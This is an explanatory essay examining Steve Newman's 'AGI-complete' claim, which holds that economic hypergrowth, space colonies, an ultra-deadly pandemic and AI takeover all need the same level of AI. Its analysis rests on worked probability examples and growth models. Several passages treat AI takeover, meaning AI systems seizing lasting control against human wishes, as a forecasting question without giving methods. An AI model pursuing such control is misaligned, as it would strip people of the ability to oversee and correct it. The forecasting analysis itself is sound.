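# The "AGI-complete" argument: whether hypergrowth, space colonisation, ultra-deadly pandemics and AI takeover need the same level of AI

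## What is the "AGI-complete" argument, and who made it?

The "AGI-complete" argument is that several predicted outcomes all need the same level of AI: an economy that doubles every year, colonies in space, an engineered plague that kills most of the people it infects, and a takeover of the world by AI systems. Different specialists study these outcomes, and there is no obvious reason why they should all need the same level. Forecasters attach many of their largest predictions, including these, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical form of AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. Some definitions cover only mental abilities, while others include every kind of paid work.

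Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-created the word processor that became Google Docs, made the argument in a post titled "The Important Thing About AGI is the Impact, Not the Name". He published it on his blog Am I Stronger Yet?, which he later renamed Second Thoughts. Soon afterwards, on January 6, 2025, he followed it with a forecast. *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) described a slow path, on which AI improves gradually through 2035 without transforming anything, and a fast path that might reach AGI by 2028. The earlier post had claimed, roughly, that the date of AGI would also be the date of every large consequence of AI, which would make a forecast of that date much more useful.

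### Newman's definition of AGI

Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans at more than 95% of economic activity, including new jobs as well as existing ones. The AI must also adapt itself to the job, so that employers don't have to rebuild the job around it.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had already proposed an "employment test" for machine intelligence in 2005, which required programs to be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do (reproduced in *AI AGI definitions timeline*). Newman's definition is harder to meet. A robot cook that costs ten times as much as a human cook does not count, however good the food. AI that took over 95% of the work people do today would not count either if the displaced workers moved into new occupations that it could not do. Farm machinery displaced agricultural labour in a similar way, and economies went on growing at ordinary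 rates.

The condition about adapting is harder to define, but it probably excludes the most. Much of what AI does well consists of problems that come with all the relevant information and a clear way to mark the answer. On the slow path in Newman's forecast, AI struggles to get beyond such problems. In August 2025, in *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, he compared the models of the time to an employee who never gets past the first hour of a new job. A person picks up the habits of the office and the history of the project while working, but those models learned nothing lasting after training. Newman admitted that he could not say exactly what they lacked, only that there was still a lot they could not do.

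### The claim about the four outcomes

Newman calls an outcome "AGI-complete" if it needs AI broad and deep enough to also make economic hypergrowth possible, meaning that output per person doubles in a year or less. The other most important outcomes on his list are space colonisation, an ultra-deadly pandemic (one that has a fatality rate well above 50% and that even a strict lockdown can't contain) and AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes.

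He argues that hypergrowth, space colonies and the pandemic each draw on so many kinds of work that whatever AI still does badly delays the rest. He also lists takeover but gives no reason for including it. This omission matters because takeover is the outcome for which many readers would most like to know how much warning to expect.

The argument contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The necessity claim is that an outcome cannot occur before AGI exists. The sufficiency claim is that once AGI exists, a lack of AI capability no longer prevents the outcome. If AI could help someone start an ultra-deadly pandemic when it could not yet do jobs such as plumbing and middle management, the necessity claim would be false for pandemics, even if AGI would be sufficient. If a space colony needed AI well beyond the human level, the sufficiency claim would be false for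 space colonisation, but the necessity claim would still be true.

The necessity claim has the more immediate practical use. Anyone who accepts it can infer from an economy still full of human workers that the worst pandemics and an AI takeover are not yet possible, which is a dangerous inference if the claim is wrong.

Newman uses hypergrowth as the yardstick for "AGI-complete", so hypergrowth meets the definition trivially. He still has to show that hypergrowth requires AI that can do 95% of economic activity, rather than, say, 60%. If 60% were enough, an outcome could need hypergrowth-level AI, and so count as "AGI-complete", without needing AGI.

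### Where the word "complete" comes from

Newman adapted his term from "AI-complete", which the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation. A problem is usually called AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI, according to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Machine translation was a standard example because people thought a machine would need to know what people know about the world to translate any given sentence.

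In the original theory, "complete" has an exact meaning. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, even where finding one seems to take impossibly long. One example is whether a school can fit its lessons into the week without a clash. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a reduction to it, meaning a fast procedure that turns any instance of the NP problem into an instance of the NP-hard one with the same answer. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

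Newman's two claims match the two parts of this definition fairly well. Hardness corresponds to necessity, the claim that AI able to bring about the outcome could also do everything else that AGI can do. Membership in the class corresponds to sufficiency, the claim that AGI could bring about the outcome. But Newman does not supply the reductions. A reduction for takeover would have to show that any AI able to seize lasting control of the world could, with little further work, also run hospitals, building sites and law firms, and it is hard to see what such a proof would look like. The term "AGI-complete" is therefore an analogy, and refuting the claim for one outcome, such as pandemics, would not refute it for another, such as hypergrowth.

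He is not alone in this. People have tried to formalise AI-completeness, but according to LessWrong the label mostly conveys that a problem is very hard. Its record is also a reason for some caution. People called both computer vision and translation AI-complete, yet both became good enough for everyday use while people were still arguing about whether AGI existed. A defender can reply that flawless translation of every possible text still takes general knowledge, and that the best translation programs today are general-purpose language models. That may be true, but the reply replaces the task people wanted done with an idealised version of it.

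The items on Newman's list are deliberately extreme. He claims that hypergrowth needs AGI, but not that faster growth does. Similarly, a pandemic that killed 5% of those infected would be a catastrophe, but not deadly enough to be a counterexample.

### Capability and deployment

Newman's claim is about a threshold, the lowest level of AI capability at which an outcome becomes possible. He is explicit that a possible outcome may not happen. Whether anyone then builds the space colony or releases the pathogen depends on money, law, motive and luck.

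Newman also separates what AI can do from what people use it for. *AGI is not a milestone*, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, bases its argument on this distinction. It argues that a technology affects the economy only through diffusion, its spread into actual use, which takes decades, so AGI would not bring a sudden economic shock. Newman seems to expect faster change. In *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, he suggested that once AI did the higher-level work and human supervisors no longer set the pace, workplaces could shift fairly quickly from using AI as a tool to having people mostly look on.

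The AGI-complete argument is about capability, so slow diffusion would not refute it. But slow diffusion would make the argument much less useful for predicting when the four outcomes will happen, because they depend on diffusion to very different degrees. Hypergrowth requires AI to be in use across most of the economy, while a pandemic requires only one group of people with the right tools. Two outcomes could therefore need exactly the same level of AI and still happen thirty years apart.

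AI that is too expensive to meet the cost-effectiveness condition for AGI could also, in principle, be good enough for a government or a well-funded terrorist group. An employer will not pay ten times a human wage for a machine, but these groups might for a single project.

Newman allows several specialised models to count together as AGI, so long as they cover the work between them. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus rejects this use of the word in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. He would be impressed if every job were replaced one at a time, each by its own dedicated system, but he would not call that "general". His objection seems fair as a point about intelligence, but it matters less for Newman's purpose, since an economy would grow just as fast whether one model or four hundred did the work. It could matter for AI takeover, where four hundred narrow systems would have to act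 together.

### How much depends on physical work

Newman's 95% covers all kinds of economic activity, so AI that could do only desk work would fall well short. Older ideas of AGI often included physical tasks too. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1970 a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. It also describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's house.

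Many recent definitions of AGI don't require physical abilities. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test limited to work that a person could do remotely at a computer. In their 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI", Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI with the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. Newman's AGI is much closer to their Replacement AI than to their AGI.

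Changing the definition of AGI changes what the argument claims, and can change whether it is true. If an AI that reasoned as well as any biologist but had no robots guided a few people in a laboratory to make an ultra-deadly pathogen, the resulting pandemic would come before AGI by Newman's definition, and the necessity claim would be false. By the definition of Hendrycks and his co-authors, AGI would already have arrived, so the same event would not be a counterexample.

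The definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", looks similar to Newman's but is much looser. "Most" could mean 51%, the definition omits new jobs and cost, and readers can disagree about how much physical work it covers. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Many people disputed this, including Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI-forecasting newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Nobody could plausibly have made the same claim about Newman's definition, because most of the world's workers were still in their jobs and no machine could replace them.

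Other definitions describe AGI by its economic effects rather than its capabilities. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists two such thresholds, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year. Marcus thinks the first is absurd, since Apple's iPhones would have passed it long ago. The second would undermine Newman's argument, because "rapid growth needs AGI" would be true by definition. The 10% threshold is also much lower than hypergrowth, since an economy growing at that rate takes a little over seven years to double.

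### One label for several thresholds

Newman argued that treating the outcomes that depend on AGI as a bundle does little harm while AGI is distant, but that people will need to tell them apart as it approaches. The AI-policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), thinks they need to do so now. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away but like many separate points from inside. Because AI is expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, the various definitions of AGI are likely to be met at widely different times. They might have been met at about the same time if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate. She would rather people name the particular milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

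Toner and Newman agree that AI's effects matter more than whether it is called AGI. They disagree about whether those effects will arrive together. Newman could still be right even though AI's abilities are jagged, because an outcome that needs nearly every ability cannot happen until AI acquires the last one it needs. But he needs a separate reason, for each outcome, to think that it depends on the abilities AI acquires last.

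## Why would such different outcomes share one capability threshold?

Newman's answer, set out in order, has five steps:

1. Each of the four outcomes requires many different kinds of work.
2. Until AI can do nearly all of that work, people have to do the remainder, and the shortage of people with the right skills limits the whole project.
3. So none of the outcomes is possible before AGI exists (the necessity claim).
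4. Once AGI exists, AI can do the work that was waiting for people, so a lack of AI capability no longer prevents any of the outcomes (the sufficiency claim).
5. So all four outcomes become possible together, when AGI arrives.

Let A be the level of AI that counts as AGI, and let T be the lowest level at which some outcome becomes possible. The necessity claim implies that T is at least A, and the sufficiency claim implies that T is at most A, so the conclusion that T equals A needs both claims.

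Step 3 does not quite follow from steps 1 and 2. Those steps concern nearly all the work that one project needs, whereas AGI can do nearly all the work in the economy, including jobs the project doesn't need. Settling Mars, for example, doesn't require estate agents or wedding photographers. Newman therefore has to assume that AI good enough for the project would also be good enough for almost everything else. There are two ways to defend this assumption. One is that a project with enough parts will probably include some of the work that AI learns last. The other is that all kinds of work may draw on the same few abilities, so AI with those abilities could do nearly any job. Newman relies mostly on the first.

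### Threshold effects

Newman took one part of his argument, the threshold effect, from Dean Ball. In a threshold effect, a small improvement in a technology makes a large difference to what people can do with it. Ball wrote about these effects in late 2024, after OpenAI released o1 and o1 Pro, models that reason at length before they answer. *Thresholds*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, opens with the first iPhone, which ran on a modified Samsung chip and was far too slow, but was just about possible in 2007.

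Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, gives a clearer example in One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*. Digital cameras got steadily sharper but remained a niche product until their pictures were roughly as good as a Polaroid's. Reaching that point took no sudden leap in sensor quality, only enough steady improvement to match what people would otherwise have bought.

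Feedback can produce a threshold too. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away if the average is slightly more than one. A little extra uranium is enough to turn the first case into the second, although the physics of each collision is the same.

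The supplement also describes a case closer to Newman's, in which human intelligence may have depended on several factors, each of which had to be good enough before the combination allowed humans to reach the moon. An AI might likewise have most of the factors it needs and achieve little until it has the last one.

These examples make it easier to believe that an outcome could become possible rather suddenly, but they give no reason to think that all four would become possible at the same time. Amateur photographers could switch to digital at one resolution, while professionals who made large prints needed a higher one. The four outcomes would coincide only if they all depended on the same last missing capability, or if the different capabilities they lacked happened to arrive at about the same time.

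### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how different pieces could arrive together. They are an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose AI masters each task in the economy on a random date in the next 20 years, with every date equally likely and each task's date independent of the others. A project that needs k tasks becomes possible when AI masters the last of them, which happens on average 20k/(k+1) years from now. This is because the k dates divide the 20 years into k+1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap comes after the last date.

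A project that needs one task therefore becomes possible in year 10 on average. The average is year 16.7 for five tasks, year 19.6 for fifty, and about two weeks before the end of the 20-year period for five hundred.

If two projects, such as a space colony and a plague, each need fifty tasks and have none in common, they become possible less than five months apart on average. Each project is broad enough to include something that AI learns very late, and the date is nearly the same for both. This is probably the best case for Newman's argument, because it explains how outcomes could become possible at about the same time without any deep connection between them.

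If all tasks in this example have the same economic weight, AI reaches 95% of economic activity, and so counts as AGI, in year 19, close to the dates of the two broad projects.

The result holds only if the project needs a wide range of work, people cannot fill the gaps that AI leaves, and no tasks are vastly harder than the rest. Relaxing any one of these conditions changes the answer a great deal.

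### How broad a project has to be

A project can become possible before AGI only if all its tasks are among the first 95% that AI masters. If the tasks are a random selection, the chance of this is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of tasks, which is 77% for five tasks and 8% for fifty. A project with fourteen or more tasks is more likely than not to come after AGI. These odds depend only on the order in which AI masters the tasks, not on how the dates are spread.

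However, the tasks in a real project are not a random sample. AI could learn fifty kinds of desk work before it learns any kind of plumbing, so a project can look very broad and still depend entirely on things that AI learns early. A long list of specialisms is therefore weak evidence for the necessity claim unless it includes something that is hard for AI.

It is also unclear what counts as one task. In the economics paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small "atomistic" tasks, which correspond roughly to basic brain functions. An official database of occupations lists teaching economics as a single task, but it includes planning a lecture, recalling theories, making slides, reading students' faces and marking their work. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine these small tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new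 occupation, but people could always decide what they wanted, ask for it, read the answer and try again.

If they are right, jobs that look unrelated require many of the same abilities, and the dates in the worked example should not be independent. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Newman relays a similar suggestion, that an AI that became superhuman at writing software might pick up general skills, such as the ability to plan and manage its own work, and then advance quickly in other fields.

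Shared abilities both support and weaken Newman's argument. If every large project needs the ability to learn on the job, and AI acquires this ability last, all the projects would become possible at the same time, however many other tasks each of them needed. But shared abilities also make a project less broad than it looks. If fifty tasks depend on only five abilities, and AI masters every task that uses an ability as soon as it has that ability, the project behaves like one with five tasks. The average date at which it becomes possible then moves from year 19.6 to year 16.7. An outcome that doesn't require the last ability could also become possible before AI acquires it.

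In a written conversation from late 2021, AI risk researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how closely such abilities are linked. Yudkowsky thought it would be strange to live for long with AIs that talked like people and had the ambition to run companies but were still not much good at science. Ngo thought that AI without much general intelligence could still become better at research than people of low ability. He found it odd to suppose that such AI could surpass those people but not reach the level of the best scientists, since human minds differ so little from one another. Current AI is much better at some tasks than others, which counts against a very close link, at least so far.

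### Whether people can fill the gaps

In the worked example, a project with 49 of its 50 tasks done is no closer to happening than a project with none done. That is unrealistic if people can do the last task.

If people can do the hardest half of the fifty tasks, the project becomes possible once AI masters the other twenty-five, on average in year 9.8 instead of year 19.6. That is slightly earlier than the average for a project that needs only one task and gets no help.

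The necessity claim depends on step 2 being almost strictly true, because even much less help than this would damage it. If people can do whichever five of a project's fifty tasks AI masters last, the project becomes possible in year 17.6 on average instead of year 19.6. But the chance that it becomes possible before AGI rises from 8% to 96%. When AI has mastered 95% of all tasks, it still can't do two or three of the project's fifty on average, so help with five is nearly always enough.

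Ngo made a general argument against step 2. He expected few sharp thresholds in the effects of AI because people would always do the tasks it could not. If AI does 5 of the 100 tasks in an industry, people do the other 95. When AI learns 10 more, people do 85, and output rises without a jump. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for our ancestors only because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from gradually.

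Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Until then, he thought, AI would add one ability at a time and would not be able to do "whole new things", which depend on many different abilities that people lack. He expected people to build mostly human industries with one AI component, take the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious. He based that last point on the behaviour of company heads, which he admitted he found hard to understand. But what they choose to attempt shows little about what they could achieve, so this part of his reply does not support a claim about capability.

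Newman gives a different reason, which is better for some outcomes. People can already do every kind of work that goes into a space mission, but there are too few of them to do it on the scale of a colony, and training more takes decades. A task that needs a scarce human skill then becomes a bottleneck task, which limits the whole result however cheaply AI does the others.

Whether people can do the work that AI cannot therefore depends on how many are needed, as well as on their skills. Someone could probably hire ten people for a project, but no one could hire ten million. This makes Step 2 much more plausible for an outcome that has to happen across a whole economy than for one a small group could bring about, even when both involve the same number of different tasks.

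### Whether a few tasks are far harder than the rest

The original example also assumes that AI has mastered everything by year 20. Suppose instead that each year AI masters about a tenth of the remaining tasks. The dates at which it masters them then follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 years. AI masters half of all tasks within the first seven years, but a few take many decades.

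The average wait for a project is now 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) years. The first of the k tasks takes 10/k years on average, the second takes 10/(k−1), and so on, up to 10 years for the last. The total is 45 years for fifty tasks and about 68 for five hundred. The table compares the two versions.

| What the project needs from AI | Average year it becomes possible, dates spread evenly over 20 years | Average year it becomes possible, exponential dates with mean 10 years |
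|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 tasks | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| 50 tasks | 19.6 | 45.0 |
| 500 tasks | 20.0 | 67.9 |
| 50 tasks, of which people can supply the hardest 5 | 17.6 | 22.2 |
| 50 tasks, of which people can supply the hardest 25 | 9.8 | 6.8 |

If the dates when AI can do each task are exponentially distributed, the projects no longer become possible at about the same time. Making a project ten times as broad delays it by about 23 years, however broad it was to begin with. Even two projects of the same breadth, each needing fifty tasks with none in common, become possible about 14 years apart on average, compared with less than five months under the previous distribution.

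Korinek and Suh's model gives some reason to take both versions seriously. They measure a task's difficulty by the computing a machine needs to do it, and they assume that the maximum difficulty machines can handle rises exponentially. In one scenario, difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of extreme cases. The share of tasks harder than x is then proportional to 1/xᵃ, where a is a fixed number. If the maximum rises as eᵍᵗ, where g is its growth rate and t is time, the share of tasks still out of reach shrinks as e⁻ᵃᵍᵗ. AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period and never finishes. This is the exponential version of the example, with a × g equal to 0.1 a year.

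In their other main case, task difficulty has a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power, so AI reaches full automation on a definite date. In their baseline, that date is 20 years away, the upper end of a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

The point about the brain is sound, but the maximum could still be very far away. The hardest tasks don't have to look impressive, either. Korinek and Suh point out that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation. They also consider a mixed scenario in which AI soon automates a large share of work, perhaps most desk jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. That would complicate Newman's argument, because AI could look very close to AGI for a long time.

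A long tail mainly weakens the sufficiency claim. In the exponential version, AI can do 95% of economic activity in year 30, but it can't complete the average fifty-task project until year 45. Newman's definition of AGI allows AI to fail at the last 5% of economic activity, and the tasks that delay the project are in that 5%.

One reply is that people could do those tasks, since they are human tasks and on average only two or three of the fifty would be missing. But Newman's argument depends on people being unable to fill such gaps shortly before AGI, so he would have to explain why they could fill them shortly afterwards. He could say that AGI would free most of the workforce from other jobs, leaving far more people available for the remaining tasks. This would work for tasks that people can learn quickly, but it would not help much if the remaining tasks required rare skills that take twenty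 years to acquire.

### Distance in capability and distance in time

Two outcomes can need very different levels of AI and still become possible within a year or two of each other, if AI improves quickly enough in between. Outcomes that need similar levels can also become possible many years apart, if AI improves slowly in between. AI takes less than ten months to get from 95% of all tasks to 99% if the dates in the example are spread evenly, but 16 years if they follow an exponential distribution.

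Suppose that in the exponential version AI starts improving ten times as fast in year 20, perhaps because AI systems have taken over AI research. The fifty-task project then becomes possible in about year 22.5 and the five-hundred-task project in about year 24.8. The gap between them shrinks from 23 years to a little over two, even though the difference in the AI capability they require hasn't changed.

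Toner makes the same distinction in a footnote about superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She considers it conceptually far from today's systems, but says nobody knows how far away it is in time. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the point with a joke that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to cover the rest. It warns against waiting to act until AI is slightly better than every person at every mental task, because there may be very little time left by then.

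If several of Newman's outcomes became possible in the same two years, this would not show that they shared a threshold, because fast progress through separate thresholds would look the same. The difference might not matter to someone who only wanted a rough date for all four, but it would matter to anyone who relied on the necessity claim for reassurance about pandemics. If AI reached the threshold for an ultra-deadly pandemic two years before AGI, that person would be wrong for those two years and could not tell from employment figures.

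## Does economic hypergrowth require AI that can do nearly every job?

Newman's argument about hypergrowth starts by supposing that AI can do half of all jobs. Whatever AI makes becomes cheap and plentiful, and the workers it replaces look for other jobs. Customers want only so much of those goods, so they spend the money they save on things that still need human labour. The number of workers limits how much of those things the economy can produce. Output rises, perhaps by a lot, and then growth returns to an ordinary rate until AI can do more of the remaining jobs.

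Economists call this a Baumol effect. It may explain why two centuries of labour-saving machinery have produced steady rather than explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) credit this point to earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In Aghion's model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly.

### Bottleneck tasks and the elasticity of substitution

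How much the jobs AI can't do limit the economy depends on how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

If the elasticity is zero, people use two things in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra wheels are useless without extra frames. If the elasticity between haircuts and phones is 0.5, and haircuts double in price relative to phones, people buy about 29% fewer haircuts for each phone but spend about 41% more on haircuts relative to phones. At an elasticity of one, relative spending stays the same. Above one, people switch enough that they spend relatively less on whichever has become more expensive.

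Newman's case needs an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. Spending then shifts towards things that machines can't make, and the tasks needed to make them become bottlenecks. Estimates for labour and capital as a whole suggest an elasticity no higher than one, but nobody has measured it for every pair of tasks in the economy, and the answer depends heavily on its value.

### How much partial automation can raise output

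Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that they revised in 2025, set out a model that fits Newman's case closely. Output Y depends on a very large number of equally important tasks:

Y = (average of yᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and r is negative. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1−r), so r = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5. As r becomes more negative, the elasticity approaches zero.

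Suppose people start by doing one unit of every task, so that output is 1. AI then learns a share f of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them at no cost. For these tasks yᵢ is now enormous, and because r is negative, yᵢʳ is practically zero. The displaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1−f) times as much labour as before. The average is therefore (1−f) × (1/(1−f))ʳ, which simplifies to (1−f)^(1−r). Raising this to the power 1/r gives the factor by which output rises:

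(1−f)^(1/r − 1)

If AI automates half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output quadruples. It doubles once because each remaining task has twice as many workers, and again because everything AI makes is abundant. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, that abundance is useless and output only doubles.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Rise in output, no substitution | Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Rise in output, elasticity 0.8 |
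|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 3,125 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.2 million times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

Ten years of hypergrowth would multiply output by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 or less, AI that did half of all tasks would come nowhere near this, and even 95% would fall short. AI would have to do 96.9% of tasks to reach it at an elasticity of 0.5, and 99.9% with no substitution. Partial automation can therefore make an economy many times richer without sustaining hypergrowth, because automating a task raises output only once, and these gains end when AI stops learning new tasks.

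With an elasticity of 0.8, a thousandfold rise requires automating only 75% of tasks. Newman's figure of 95% is about right for an elasticity of 0.5, but he has no evidence that 0.5 is the correct value. If the elasticity were even modestly higher, hypergrowth would not require AI that can do nearly every job.

The elasticity of substitution may be higher over long periods. Trammell and Korinek note that economists often estimate a very low elasticity between energy and other inputs over a year or two, and a much higher one when firms have time to redesign what they do. Other tasks may behave similarly. But no economy has ever had a hundred times as much of one half of its goods as of the other, so today's estimates may be a poor guide to that case.

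The model also simplifies by assuming that every task has the same weight, that the list of tasks never changes, and that a displaced lorry driver can become a surgeon without training. The last assumption makes partial automation look more productive than it would be, since real workers would move more slowly and be worse at their new jobs.

The assumption that automation costs nothing exaggerates the gains too. With AI able to do 95% of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, output reaches 200 times its old level, half of the maximum, only when there are 361 machine workers for every human one. (A machine worker here is a machine that gets as much done as a person at a task that AI has learned.)

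The meaning of "95% of economic activity" also becomes unclear. If AI does 90% of today's tasks, and their prices fall to zero, people will spend all their money on the other 10%. Measured by spending at that point, AI would account for almost none of the economy. Newman's percentage seems to make sense only if it weights tasks by their importance before AI made them cheap and includes any new jobs people have moved into.

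### Hypergrowth for a few years

Newman defines hypergrowth by its speed and does not specify how long it has to last, so even a short burst would count. In the model, fairly limited AI could double output in a single year. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would only have to take over 29% of people's work within that year. Similarly, one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for very fast growth is that automating a large share of tasks in a short time would raise output enough to make growth extremely high for a while, even if it later fell back.

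If one such year counts, hypergrowth clearly doesn't require AGI. It seems fairer to read Newman as meaning sustained growth, but even that could go on for years before AGI. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could rise 400-fold before AI reached 95% of tasks. That is between eight and nine doublings, enough for the economy to double every year for eight years. With no substitution, it could double every year for four years.

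Whether this happens depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks. To keep output doubling every year at an elasticity of 0.5, AI has to take over 29% of the remaining work each year. In the earlier example, where AI masters tasks at a steady pace over 20 years, it reaches this rate in about year 16.6, when it can do 83% of tasks. Hypergrowth therefore starts about two and a half years before Newman's AGI, which arrives in year 19. With no substitution, hypergrowth starts in year 18, when AI can do 90% of tasks.

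In the version of the example with a long tail of hard tasks, AI learns only about a tenth of the remaining tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, output then grows by about 22% a year, which is very fast by historical standards but never becomes hypergrowth. Growth is the same just before and just after AI can do 95% of tasks. In the model, growth depends on how fast the remaining human work disappears, and no percentage short of 100% is a special threshold.

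Fast growth could also bring AGI closer without any improvement in the technology. A robot cook that costs ten times as much as a human one is too expensive to count towards Newman's AGI. But as AI takes over other jobs, wages rise in the jobs that are left. In the model with free automation, wages rise as much as output does, so they reach ten times their old level once AI does 68% of tasks (again at an elasticity of 0.5). The robot cook, at its original price, then costs the same as a human one. Trammell and Korinek argue more generally that if machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. So hypergrowth could, to some extent, cause AGI by Newman's definition, whereas he expected AGI to come first.

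### What economists assume and find

Most economists who model very fast growth assume that machines can replace people across the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek explain that when every task needs some human labour, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because people are the scarce input. Once machines can do everything, they can also build more machines, and output is roughly A × K, where K is the number of machines and A is how many new ones each machine can build in a year. Growth then continues even if the technology never improves, and it accelerates if A rises.

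They find that automating all production would greatly raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions, but this still falls some way short of hypergrowth. For the stock of machines to double every year when people reinvest a fifth of output and nothing wears out, each machine must be able to build five more in a year. Newman's sufficiency claim allows for this, because how fast machines can build more machines is a limit on capital, not on what AI can do.

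Erdil and Besiroglu use a lower growth threshold than Newman. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, which would double it about every 2.6 years if sustained. In 2023 they estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by growth this fast by the end of the century. Their result requires AI to substitute for people in most or all tasks.

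One of their calculations estimates how cheap digital workers would have to be for hypergrowth. They suppose that firms can buy digital workers as they buy equipment, and that technology does not otherwise improve. The economy then grows by more than 30% a year if one digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computer hardware and a rough estimate of the computing done by a human brain. This is low enough if people save a fifth of output, as Western countries have done in the past. For output to double every year at the same saving rate, the cost would have to fall to roughly $4,000. However, the estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and the calculation assumes software that does every job as efficiently as the brain.

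Korinek and Suh also treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity below one. When AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth in their simulations looks much like that of the past century. When AI reaches full automation within 5 or 20 years, growth is about ten times as fast. Rich countries have typically grown by 2% or 3% a year, so this means roughly 20% to 30% a year, less than the 100% that Newman has in mind.

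They also find a threshold that comes before full automation, but it is not a counterexample to Newman because the growth it allows cannot last without further automation. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks but there are only three machine workers for each person. There are too few machines to do all the automatable work, so people still do some of it. An extra machine is therefore just as useful as an extra person, and the economy grows as though AI could do everything, which can be very fast. This lasts only until there are nine machines per person, a point the economy can reach quickly. After that, people work only on the last 10% of tasks, and those tasks limit growth again unless AI has learned to do more of them in the meantime.

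In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays reasonable. His examples of likely bottlenecks include growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics, decision-making and policing. Hospitality, design, customer support, literature and the work of judges may be supplementary.

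In the model behind the table, every task is a bottleneck, so Restrepo's distinction weakens the case for 95%. If a fifth of economic activity were supplementary, AI that could do only the other four-fifths would be enough for sustained growth, though it would fall far short of AGI. Restrepo assumes that AI could do all work given enough computing power, so he doesn't test this case, but he suggests that much of today's work may never need automating. However, his list of bottlenecks is very broad, and several items on it, such as maintenance and policing, involve the kinds of physical and social work that are hardest for AI.

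In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as the total supply of computing power, and somewhat faster if AI also does scientific research. He finds no sudden explosion in output, because computing power would have to explode first. If research becomes harder at the rate that some economists estimate for the United States, computing power would have to double about every 16 months for output to double every year. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that computing power has recently grown faster than that, with the stock in Nvidia chips doubling about every ten months over six years. But buyers managed this partly by spending a larger share of their money on chips, and they can't keep raising that share forever.

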